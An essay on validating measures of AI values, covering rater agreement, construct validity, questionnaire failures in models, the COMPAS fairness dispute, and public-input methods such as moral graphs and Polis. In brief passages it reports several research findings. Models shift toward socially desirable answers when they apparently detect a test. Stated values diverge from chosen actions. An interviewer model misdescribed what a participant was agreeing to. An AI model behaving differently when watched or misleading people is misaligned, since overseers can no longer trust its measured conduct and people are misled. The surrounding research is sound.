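People usually call a kappa of this size moderate. The nurses agree well beyond chance, so we can say they read the rubric in a similar way. But we can't be very confident in the grade of any single reply, because the other nurse would give one reply in five the opposite grade. The agreement also doesn't show that the nurses are grading respect. Both may be rewarding politeness instead, which would produce the same level of agreement.

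The clinic should look at the whole table as well as kappa. Here the disagreements cancel out, so both nurses would report that 60% of replies are respectful. If Nurse A had said yes to all 20 of the disputed replies, she would report 70% and Nurse B 50%, yet kappa would rise slightly, to 0.60. Raw agreement can mislead even more. If both nurses had said yes to 78 replies and no to 2, and had disagreed on the other 20, with each saying yes to 10 of them, raw agreement would still be 0.80 but kappa would be only 0.05. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) recommends measures that correct for chance, and found that researchers who check a language model's labels mostly report raw agreement or a correlation instead.

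*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to judge models, linking their random errors to reliability and their systematic errors to validity. Averaging over more grades reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as always favouring long replies. Training can exploit these systematic errors.

### Content validity

Next, the auditor looks quickly at the scores to see whether they seem plausible, which Jacobs and Wallach call face validity. If the clinic's rudest replies score highest, the measure fails and the auditor can skip the remaining checks.

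Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole of a value and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into three parts. First, the auditor has to state which conception of the value the measure uses. Second, the measure has to include the right ingredients. Income alone is a poor measure of socioeconomic status, for example, because an artist with a low income may have a lot of wealth. Third, the way the measure combines its ingredients has to match how they relate to the value. The clinic's respect rubric adds up five criteria of equal weight, so a reply that acknowledges what the patient wants, sets out her options with their drawbacks, and offers a way forward would still score 0.80 if it then ordered her to take one of the options. Most patients would probably find that reply disrespectful because of the order.

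Researchers usually test content validity by asking people who know the subject. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, built a questionnaire on how far users feel that an AI system acts in line with their values. They collected 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires and cut these to 274 by removing repetitive, irrelevant or overly specific ones. Seven experts then rated the relevance of each statement from 1 to 4, and the team kept the 106 that averaged above 2.5. That cutoff is low, and the experts all came from the team's professional network. The clinic would do better to include patients.

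A judge model may also fail to use the definition that the experts approved. Desai and colleagues examined 50 tasks in which social scientists had prompted a language model to measure a concept. In 29 of them, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Including a full definition doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, and Desai and colleagues cite work in which detailed definitions sometimes made the labels worse. So the clinic has to check the judge's grades on borderline replies, such as one that offers a choice in a medical emergency.

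### Convergent and discriminant validity

A measure has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of other validated measures of the same thing. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low score from a model of teacher effectiveness despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. When measures disagree like this, the auditor has to find out which one is wrong.

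Agreement between measures can also be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two systems for predicting reoffending would agree if both counted arrests as crimes, and their agreement would hide the shared mistake. Similarly, two judge models might both give high marks to the phrase "the decision is yours".

A measure has discriminant validity if it correlates with measures of other things only as much as those things are related to what it is meant to measure. Suppose the clinic's respect scores rise with the length of the reply. Respectful replies may well be longer, because explaining options takes space, but the scores may also depend on length itself. The auditor can test this by padding some replies with sentences that add no options and grading them again. If the scores go up, the measure lacks discriminant validity.

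Hegemann and colleagues ran both kinds of test. Their final questionnaire has 13 statements in two groups, one on whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user and the other on whether its actions reflect it. Scores on the two groups correlated at 0.60 and 0.64 with trust in the system, as the team expected, and at only 0.11 and 0.17 with a general liking for technology. The second group was harder to separate from a belief that the system is competent. The raw correlation was 0.67, rising to 0.76 on an index that allows for noise in both questionnaires. That is below the team's cut-off of 0.85 for calling two things distinct, but the overlap is large. The team also compared people who watched a self-driving car make a risky left turn with people who watched a careful one. Their ratings of whether the car's actions reflected the user's values differed by about 0.8 standard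 deviations, a large gap. This result supports the questionnaire, but the careful car also looks more competent, so people may have been rating competence instead.

Two measures with similar names sometimes disagree because they measure different things. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) compares models with people both on which values they put first and on how they organise trade-offs among values. The results of the two comparisons are only loosely related, so if an auditor reported either one simply as "value alignment", readers would not know which was meant.

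Most researchers validate a measure in only one way, if at all. Desai and colleagues examined 50 tasks and found no reported validation for 8 and only one kind for 28, usually a comparison with human labels or another accepted measure. Alexandria's 81% agreement with human raters is evidence of this kind. Such evidence is useful, but its strength depends on the labels, and in one case researchers had labelled only 50 of 68,000 posts.

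### Factors behind many scores

With enough measures and enough AI systems, an auditor can test convergent and discriminant validity together. Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors, produce the scores we see:

x = Lf + e

Here *x* is the list of scores for one system, *f* is the system's level on each hidden factor, *L* is how strongly each factor affects each score, and *e* is the error specific to each measure. If two measures of respect are valid, the same factor should affect both strongly and affect a measure of candour less.

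Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this method to capabilities, using the results of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that this factor largely reflected model size, since bigger models do better at almost everything, and so proposed a factor model in which size influences the factors and scores follow an S-shaped curve. The two largest factors then accounted for 41% and 36%. However, using the curve without the size term produced nearly the same split, so the curve probably explains most of the change. The new factor model also predicted results on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

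In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered 45 questionnaires written for people, and a single component accounted for 47% of the differences between models. These results aren't evidence about values, but a library of value measures could have the same problem. If it did, it would measure few separate things despite having many names for them. The common component might be a real value, but it could also reflect model size or a habit of giving agreeable answers.

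The clinic can't use this method on its own because it has only one assistant. Looking for factors across that assistant's replies would show which qualities tend to appear in the same reply, not which tend to appear in the same system. Kearns also doubts that released models form a proper statistical population, since developers may release only the ones that test well.

### Why a questionnaire for people may fail on a model

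Psychologists have spent decades validating questionnaires about values and personality. A model's scores on them can be read in the usual way only if the questions measure the same thing in models as in people, a property called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats this property as a necessary condition for comparing people with models, and one that researchers have to test before they interpret the scores.

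The clearest evidence that questionnaires fail to capture models' values comes from reversed questions. A questionnaire might include both "I keep things tidy" and "I don't mind a mess". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (Meyer et al., 2026) gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models and compared their answers with those of two large human samples. Average scores on the normal and reversed questions correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, but at between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. Models that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Response habits like this accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

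*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews further problems. In one experiment, three models took a standard personality test, but their answers did not show the five traits that the test finds in people. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely answers to a set of questions correlate, was sometimes good anyway, so a good alpha does not rule out this failure. In another experiment, models' answers became more socially desirable as they went through more questions, shifting by up to 1.2 standard deviations, apparently because the models had detected that they were being tested.

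Some researchers dispute how strict the invariance requirement should be. *GYROval* uses an index of support for freedom and equality of choice that lacks invariance across countries even among people. An auditor who insisted on strict invariance would have to throw out many comparisons between humans. But the results on reversed questions are a problem under any standard, because a questionnaire isn't measuring the intended value if respondents who agree with a statement also tend to agree with its opposite.

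### What models say and what they do

A measure has predictive validity if its scores predict something relevant outside the measure. For a questionnaire, the obvious thing to predict is behaviour. Hegemann and colleagues cite ValueActionLens, a study that found discrepancies between the values models stated and the actions they selected. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* found a gap between self-report and behaviour even with a questionnaire written for language models, so better questions may not be enough to close it.

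In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations from four existing collections, covering social life, AI deployment, everyday dilemmas and short moral choices. Twenty of the configurations were models trained to follow instructions, and the other 15 were base models, which have only learned to continue text.

Each model responded to the same situations in several tasks. In the rating task, it rated one prepared response at a time by how close it was to the model's own thinking, on a six-step scale. In the choice task, it chose between two prepared responses and received every pair in both orders. In the free task, it wrote its own answer without access to the prepared responses, and the team later asked it to choose between that answer and each prepared response.

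The same model could give quite different results on different tasks. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network, but it consistently chose a different response in the choice task. When it wrote freely, it recommended finding a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources.

The team set its standards in advance. To support a claim, a configuration had to give usable data for at least 80% of the material in every collection. The effect also had to be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and consistent across the collections.

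| Question | Configurations with an estimate | Configurations meeting the standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do ratings predict choices? | 17 | 10 | the higher-rated response won about 73% of the time |
| Do ratings, choices and free answers share one value profile? | 17 to 23 | 0 | rank correlations of 0.73, 0.43 and 0.50 |
| Does the model prefer its own earlier answer? | 24 | 17 | median of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
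| Does the order of the options matter? | 23 | 18 | shifts of up to 16 percentage points |

The most encouraging result for measuring values is the link between ratings and choices. The median for the ten configurations that met the standard was 73%, compared with 50% expected by chance, with ties counted as half. More than ten configurations probably have this link, because all 17 estimates were positive in every collection and statistically significant. The other seven therefore fell short because too many of their answers were missing or unreadable. The remaining 18 configurations, mostly base models, gave too little usable data to tell whether the link holds for them.

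The evidence for one shared profile is weaker. Software scored the responses on Schwartz's ten values, and the team compared how the values ranked in each task. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers. Ratings and choices concern the same prepared responses, which may explain part of their closer match. No configuration met the standard for a shared profile, because the main scorer found no value in almost half of the free answers. The claim is therefore unproven but not refuted. The profile from a standard 40-question survey of values did worst, with a correlation of 0.04 with the free-answer profile, though only 14 configurations had data for this comparison.

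The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations that met the standard. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second. An auditor who shows each pair only once may therefore record a preference that would disappear if the options were swapped.

Models also strongly preferred their own earlier answers, and still did after the swap. They often chose their own answer even when its value profile had drifted from the profile of their ratings, so this preference may simply reflect a liking for their own writing style rather than stable values.

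The software that scored the free answers was another source of disagreement. The team ran five scorers on the same texts. One found several values in 96% of the answers, while another found several in only 1%. One of the most widely used kinds of classifier gave the same leading value 82% of the time when it was applied to whole answers instead of single sentences, but two scorers of other kinds matched it only about 32% of the time. Three people labelled 200 of the answers, and their agreement was moderate (Fleiss's kappa of 0.42). Yet the models ranked in almost the same order for overall consistency with all five scorers. Chetvergov and colleagues warn against being reassured by this, because every ranking included the same data on ratings and choices.

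The study supports claims about a particular task, such as "when it had to choose, this model tended to pick the responses it rated higher", but not the claim "this model values security". It tested only open-weight models, and they chose only between pieces of text. It therefore doesn't show whether a model that picks the honest response would also act honestly with access to a patient's records.

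### Testing answers when nobody knows the right one

Economists who put a price on clean rivers face a similar difficulty, because no market shows what a clean river is worth. They ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, then check whether the answers change when they should. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied this approach to language models. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000, and repeated every question ten times.

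Economic theory predicts that a model should recommend "yes" less often as the tax rises, whatever the right price is. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this test completely at an income of $75,000, answering yes in all 600 trials of the first round, including those at $3,000 a year. At the top price, GPT-4o mini still answered yes 87% of the time, but the rate fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which are newer models.

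A larger benefit should also be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued cleaning a whole region less than cleaning the local watershed inside it. The two newest models passed every test of theory that Alexander and Kling could score.

Passing didn't make the numbers right, since at the same income the two newest models valued the policies at about four and six times what people did. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes at a tax of $3,000, but when asked to name a maximum tax, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. Alexander and Kling also note that their prompt always listed "No" before "Yes". Order mattered a lot in STONIC, so a habit tied to the position or wording of the options could explain some of the yes votes.

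The clinic can test its respect measure in the same way, because people who can't agree on the correct score for a reply may still agree on what should change it. Adding a real second option should raise the score. Replacing the patient's name should not change the score, and neither should adding "the decision is yours" to a reply that offers no choice. A measure is broken if it fails these checks and coherent if it passes, but a coherent measure may still rest on a poor idea of respect or follow a rule of thumb that happens to pass.

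### The case for narrow measures

None of this evidence shows that a model has a stable set of values, but many useful measures don't need one. Hegemann and colleagues left out a retest because they expect a person's sense of alignment to depend on the interaction rather than on a lasting trait. Their questionnaire can still compare two versions of a travel assistant.

The clinic can make an equally modest claim. It could report that in March the assistant set out more than one option in 40% of its replies about medication, as graded by nurses whose agreement had a kappa of 0.58. To defend this claim, the clinic needs a representative sample, reliable grading and a criterion that patients accept as part of respect. It doesn't need to show that the assistant cares about autonomy or would rank it above security in a questionnaire.

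But a narrow claim covers only the kind of case the auditor sampled, so the clinic would have to start again if it used the assistant for children's health. A stable profile would have let the clinic extrapolate, but the STONIC results give only a little support for doing so. If a model's higher-rated response wins 73% of the time, the tendency will show up over hundreds of choices, but predictions of single choices from its ratings would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

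## Deciding what to measure when people disagree

The clinic's nurses agree fairly well on which replies meet the respect rubric, but patients may not accept the rubric itself. One patient thinks a respectful assistant sets out her options and leaves her to choose. Another finds that evasive and would feel more respected if told plainly what a good doctor would do. These two disagree about what respect means. Other people agree on what the values mean but disagree about which should take priority, for example when a patient wants to stop taking her pills this week but safety is a reason to continue. People can also disagree about who is entitled to decide: patients, nurses, the clinic's managers or the company that built the assistant.

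Better measurement can't settle any of these disputes on its own. A more reliable respect score still measures only one conception of respect. Accurate scores for respect and safety don't determine how much of one to give up for the other, so somebody has to choose the value weights. Researchers can survey people about who should decide, but someone must first choose whom to survey. Measurement can still show exactly what the two sides disagree about, as it did in a well-known dispute about fairness.

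### Two measures of fairness, two verdicts

COMPAS is software that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. This table is based on counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats every score above 4 as "higher risk".

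| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: share of those without a new arrest who had the higher-risk label | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: share of those with a new arrest who had the low-risk label | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value: share of higher-risk labels that proved right | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

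ProPublica concluded that the software was biased, because Black defendants who had no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher-risk. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, rejected this finding in its *Response to ProPublica*. It appealed to predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk label is right about equally often for both groups. ProPublica replied that this test suits the judge, who sees the label and wants to know what it predicts. A defendant who won't reoffend cares more about his chance of getting the wrong label.

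The two measures are easy to confuse. In its reply, ProPublica states that 45% of Black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones, but those percentages are of defendants who had no new arrest. Among defendants labeled higher risk, the software was wrong slightly less often about Black defendants (about 37%) than white defendants (about 41%).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that such a conflict was unavoidable. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the other three rows of the table. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the software correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses:

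FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those the software flags go on to reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, half reoffend. The software flags 300 of those 500, along with 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, a quarter reoffend. The software flags 150 of those 250, along with 100 of the other 750, so its false positive rate is 13%. When base rates differ and the software makes mistakes, predictive parity means that the false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups.

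Equal error rates would have a drawback too. If, in both groups, the software wrongly flagged 20% of the non-reoffenders and missed 40% of the reoffenders, a flag would be right 75% of the time in the first group but only 50% of the time in the second. A judge who treated all flags alike would be too hard on the second group.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Fixing it changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates ProPublica had complained about, so the argument continued. A more basic problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing, and the gap would be smaller in a true record of offending, which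 nobody has. Adjusting the data to make base rates equal is no substitute for such a record. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study in which this adjustment seemed to produce parity on the usual measures but left a disparity of about 10% by a more direct test.

### How much the conflict matters in practice

The proof rules out only exact equality on all the measures, which few people need. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small gaps between groups and found many models that were approximately fair by several conflicting measures. The proof also assumes that people's behaviour is fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates if people change their behaviour in response to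 it. This result shows only that such rules exist, so it doesn't help a court whose defendants don't respond in the required way.

Adding more fairness measures to the library doesn't remove the conflict either. Earlier proofs each covered a particular combination of criteria, whereas *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) covers every finite list of criteria and recovers the earlier results as the list grows.

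An auditor therefore has to ask what the score is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. If a doctor reads a clinical score against a single threshold, a given score has to correspond to the same risk in every group. If a clinic's assistant flags urgent messages for a nurse to call back, a missed case could lead to a death, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call. The clinic therefore has good reason to start by comparing how often the assistant misses urgent messages from older and younger patients.

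This reasoning relies on a judgment about harm that is not in the table. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) even argues on ethical grounds against using equal false positive rates, the measure that made COMPAS notorious, as a measure of fairness at all. But the identity did improve the argument, because both sides could then see that they were also disagreeing about whose errors matter. Until then, each side could accuse the other of bad statistics, as *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* accused ProPublica.

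### What an average hides

Suppose the clinic asks 100 patients to rate a blunt reply for respect from 0 to 6. The mean is 3 if 50 patients give it 0 and 50 give it 6, and also if all 100 give it 3. In the first case the reply offends half the patients and delights the rest, while in the second nobody feels strongly. A developer who trains on the mean will treat the two cases alike.

The same thing can happen when people rate the criteria themselves. In a follow-up to its survey on model behaviour, OpenAI asked participants to rate possible rubric items from −10 to +10, where the sign meant "avoid this" or "do this" and the size showed how much they cared. An item that half the participants rate +8 and half rate −8 averages zero, the same as one nobody cares about. Participants could also write their own items, but only the person who wrote an item rated it, so the ratings can't show whether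 anyone else would object.

The simplest remedy is to report the distribution. The clinic would publish both the 3 and the even split behind it, which is enough for anyone inspecting the assistant. But the developer still wouldn't know what the assistant should do, because the assistant can send only one reply to each message.

If people disagree because they mean two different things by respect, the clinic can keep a measure for each, perhaps naming them "offers a choice" and "gives plain advice". Patients could then say which they want. Whoever reports the results may publish only the number that looks better, so the clinic should have to report both every time.

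Some choices can't vary by patient, such as whether the assistant may ever tell someone how to taper off a drug without a doctor. The clinic could name a body to decide these, such as a panel of patients and nurses that publishes its vote and reasons. US employment law has a precedent in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which counts a protected group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. Nobody could derive 80% from a definition of fairness, but employers know the threshold, and people who think it is wrong know which institution to argue with.

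These remedies can work together if the written rules show which one applies where. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays on the record. The clinic could mark "name the main risk" as settled and "give plain advice" as contested. Someone would need to be responsible for the marks, since a developer could avoid trouble by calling a contested rule settled.

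### Interviewing people about their values

Moral graph elicitation is a method for combining individual values into a shared target for an AI system without averaging them. Klingefjord and colleagues tried it on 500 Americans recruited to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation.

1. The participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One comes from the Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and the last asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
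2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks about choices she has made herself and what she paid attention to then.
3. The interviewer turns her answers into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. It tries to keep only those that matter to her for their own sake.
4. Software compares her card with the existing ones. If it finds one that seems to express the same value, she sees that card and says how well it represents her.
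5. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The participant reads three of these and says whether the person became wiser.
6. If a majority agree that the person did, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second for that context.
7. PageRank, the algorithm that Google made famous for ranking web pages, picks the leading values in each context. An arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more, so support can pass along a chain of arrows.

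Here, value B is "wiser" than value A in a context if someone who learns to choose by B no longer needs A, because B makes clear what mattered about A or balances it with something else that matters.

The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle in which the arrows led back to where they started. Klingefjord and colleagues left out about 4% of value conflicts because they could find no balancing value that both sides accepted. In the abortion scenario, they used a language model to find 60 conversations with participants who had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This suggests that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone choosing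 experts beforehand, though the evidence is one value in one scenario.

Participants liked the process. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. A third figure, 89%, is harder to interpret because the paper describes it both as the share who thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph and as the share who endorsed the "wiser" value ahead of their own. The second would be a much stronger result.

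One published interview raises a further doubt, because the process seems to have resolved the participant's objection by misdescribing what she was agreeing to. She began by writing that abortion was murder, and the interviewer eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence". She objected that she could not support a chatbot encouraging people of other religions in their faith. GPT-4 told her that the card would guide the chatbot's interactions with her specifically, and she accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". However, the graph is supposed to be a shared target, and the leading value in her part of it was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises each person's own relationship with their faith.

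GPT-4 also wrote the stories that people judged, and it was told to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. Researchers could test this by writing stories in which the change of value is reversed and seeing whether people approve of those too.

### Voting on short statements

A simpler method is to let people vote on statements, as Anthropic did in a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes how about 1,000 demographically representative participants drafted a set of principles on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Polis looks for statements with support across groups that otherwise disagree.

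Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Polis exercises for comparison, each with 300 people representative of the US. One repeated Anthropic's question about rules for a chatbot, and the other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion. The moral graph did better than Polis on every survey question they considered relevant to legitimacy. But the survey measured how participants felt, and it was run by the team that designed the moral graph. People may also find a long interview satisfying regardless of what happens to their answers.

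Their criticism of the statements is easier to check. Statements that won broad support in Anthropic's project included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Almost anyone can vote for the second because each voter can interpret it differently, so the vote leaves their disagreement about its meaning hidden and unresolved. Several principles may also apply to the same message, and may even contradict one another, without any guidance on which takes priority.

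Values cards are more specific, but one test casts some doubt on how specific they are. Participants were as likely to choose cards written for a different question (38.3% of the times they saw one) as cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that many cards are general enough to fit any question.

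Voting has the better record so far. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that a model trained on the Polis principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's standard principles. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on their graph. Short statements are also easy for outsiders to read. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles let the public understand and debate a model's values, which people can hardly do with thousands of choices made by paid raters. The clinic could first hold a vote to find out which issues divide its patients, then conduct interviews about only those issues.

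### Public input since 2025

Developers have continued to ask the public while keeping the final decision for themselves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with its Model Spec. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports earlier pilot studies of about the same size. These surveys can reveal disagreements that the company hadn't noticed, but OpenAI still chose the questions and which changes to accept.

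*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, which surveys the field as of June 2026, concludes that the major companies have explored efforts to democratise alignment, but that these don't seem to have been meaningfully adopted. OpenAI's changes are a partial exception, though adopting suggestions is a much smaller step than giving the public a binding vote.

Other researchers want users to contest values while using a system. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 people who use language models for research to keep diaries of responses that didn't fit the situation, then held four workshops on what the participants wanted to do about them. The participants mostly described unexpected answers and failed tasks, not breaches of an ethical principle. They imagined controls such as maps and sliders, and some saw refusing to use the system as a way to respond. The sample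 came from the team's own academic networks, so we can't infer from it what patients would want. But the study suggests that the clinic will miss complaints if it only asks people about values by name. A patient is more likely to report that the assistant kept telling her to see a doctor than that it failed to respect her autonomy.

### Whether the inputs are of the wrong kind

In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that designers of many AI systems pursue values through stand-ins that aren't values, and that no such stand-in will work across a wide range of circumstances. Amazon, for example, wanted software to find the best job candidates and had it look for people who resembled successful past hires. Most of those hires were men, so the software marked down applications that mentioned women's clubs. Chang would instead have systems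 work from people's considered judgments of value and use different algorithms for different kinds of choice.

Some of the clinic's criteria are clearly vulnerable to this objection, since a reply can set out more than one option and still be contemptuous. But a nurse who decides whether a reply leaves the choice with the patient is already making an evaluative judgment, and the rubric records it. The clinic also limits the respect measure to cases where more than one course is medically reasonable, which is close to Chang's advice to treat different kinds of choice separately. So the objection is strong against a single, easily measured proxy applied everywhere, such as reply length, and weaker against a narrow rubric that people apply with judgment. Stating criteria explicitly also helps, because critics could identify the flaw in Amazon's criterion once they knew what it was.

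Chang's other argument, about trade-offs, is that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good, contrary to what we usually assume. Chang calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Suppose someone is choosing between two very different careers and finds neither better. If they were exactly equal, a small rise in salary for one would make it the better choice, but often it doesn't. Many technologists would say that the person lacks information or that "better" is vague. Chang replies that we can be in the same position when comparing the taste of two teas in front of us, where nothing is hidden. Chang adds that if the problem were vagueness, tossing a coin would be an acceptable way to decide, but nobody should settle a foster care placement that way.

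A weighted total can't represent parity. Suppose reply A scores 0.9 for candour and 0.5 for respect, and reply B scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, both average 0.7. If A's candour rises to 0.95, A averages 0.725 and ranks higher, although a thoughtful nurse might still think neither reply is better.

The clinic could instead agree on a range of weights and rank one reply above another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. Suppose candour may count for anything from 30% to 70%. B beats the improved A 0.78 to 0.635 at 30%, but A wins 0.815 to 0.62 at 70%, so the software would leave the two unranked and send the case to a person. Chang might object that this treats parity as doubt about the weights, but the draft says that mathematics of this general kind could be useful even to people who explain hard cases differently.

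In Chang's view, people settle such cases by committing themselves to one option, and this can give them reasons they didn't have before. If that is right, predicting what people would commit to, even with more data, could never replace a decision by the person entitled to choose, who in the case of the sleeping pills is usually the patient. But an assistant that answers a thousand messages a day can't refer every close call to a panel. The clinic would have to commit to a policy in advance for most of them and keep individual review for the serious ones.

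### When the measure replaces the value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen warns of what he calls value capture. People begin with rich values that they can't fully state. They then enter a setting that offers a simple version of those values, usually a number, and they start to reason from that version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up walking to raise the count, even on a bad knee.

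Edelman and colleagues give the example of schools, where political pressure focuses attention on standardised test scores and debate then centres on how to raise them. The wish for schools to produce creative or well-rounded citizens drops out of the debate because nobody has expressed it in a form that can compete with test scores. In the clinic, staff might begin by asking whether patients feel respected and end up asking how to raise the average score to 0.8.

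This objection weakens the usual defence of explicit measures, that people can see and challenge them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, presents the Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise. A patient can point to a bad criterion for respect only while she still has an idea of respect that doesn't come from the rubric. If everyone at the clinic learns what respect is from the dashboard, nobody will object to the criteria, even though everyone can see them.

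Hiding the criteria would not help, since people can adopt a score as their goal without understanding it. The clinic can preserve a standard outside the rubric by collecting complaints in patients' own words and by asking some nurses to judge replies before they have seen the rubric. If those nurses' judgments increasingly differ from judgments made with the rubric, the rubric may be missing something. If complaints that don't fit any criterion disappear, either the rubric has become very good or people have stopped thinking beyond it. New patients are the best people to ask which is true.

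### The case for thicker models of value

Edelman and colleagues think values should be recorded as structured representations, which they call "thick models of value", rather than as preferences or plain text. Suppose one group wants free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits because speech can threaten dignity and safety. A ranking of the two policies would make this look like a difference in taste. If the reasons are recorded too, each group can test the other's argument, and they may find a policy that addresses both concerns.

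The clinic's library would therefore record why each value matters and to whom. If patients want choices because earlier doctors ignored them, the entry would make clear that a reply listing five options without responding to what they wrote misses the point. Reasons also help with new cases, such as a patient who asks the assistant to choose for her.

The values cards from the moral graph are one of the main examples of this approach, but Klingefjord, Edelman and Lowe worked on both papers, so neither paper is independent support for the other. A strict rule about what counts as a value also brings back the question of who decides. The woman who wrote "Do what Jesus would want you to do" had stated something she tries to live by, but under the format it counted as a slogan to get behind. The card that replaced it may be a better guide for a chatbot. She could dispute that only if the library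 kept her original sentence next to the card, along with the rule that excluded it and the name of the person who wrote the rule.

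## Auditing a model's conduct over many cases

The clinic's assistant answers about a thousand messages a day, and an auditor who reads one reply about sleeping pills learns very little about the rest. To learn how the assistant behaves in general, the auditor works through six steps.

1. State a claim that could turn out to be false. "The assistant is safe" is too vague, but "in September, no more than 3% of the assistant's replies gave unsafe advice" will do if the clinic has defined unsafe advice.
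2. Define the population of cases the claim covers. Here it is every reply sent in September, including replies in Spanish and the fortieth reply in a long conversation.
3. Draw a random sample from that population, or record how the sample departs from a random one.
4. Score each response with a validated measure.
5. Correct the total for the measure's known errors.
6. Report the result with its margin of error, the versions of the model and the rubric, and the kinds of case the sample left out.

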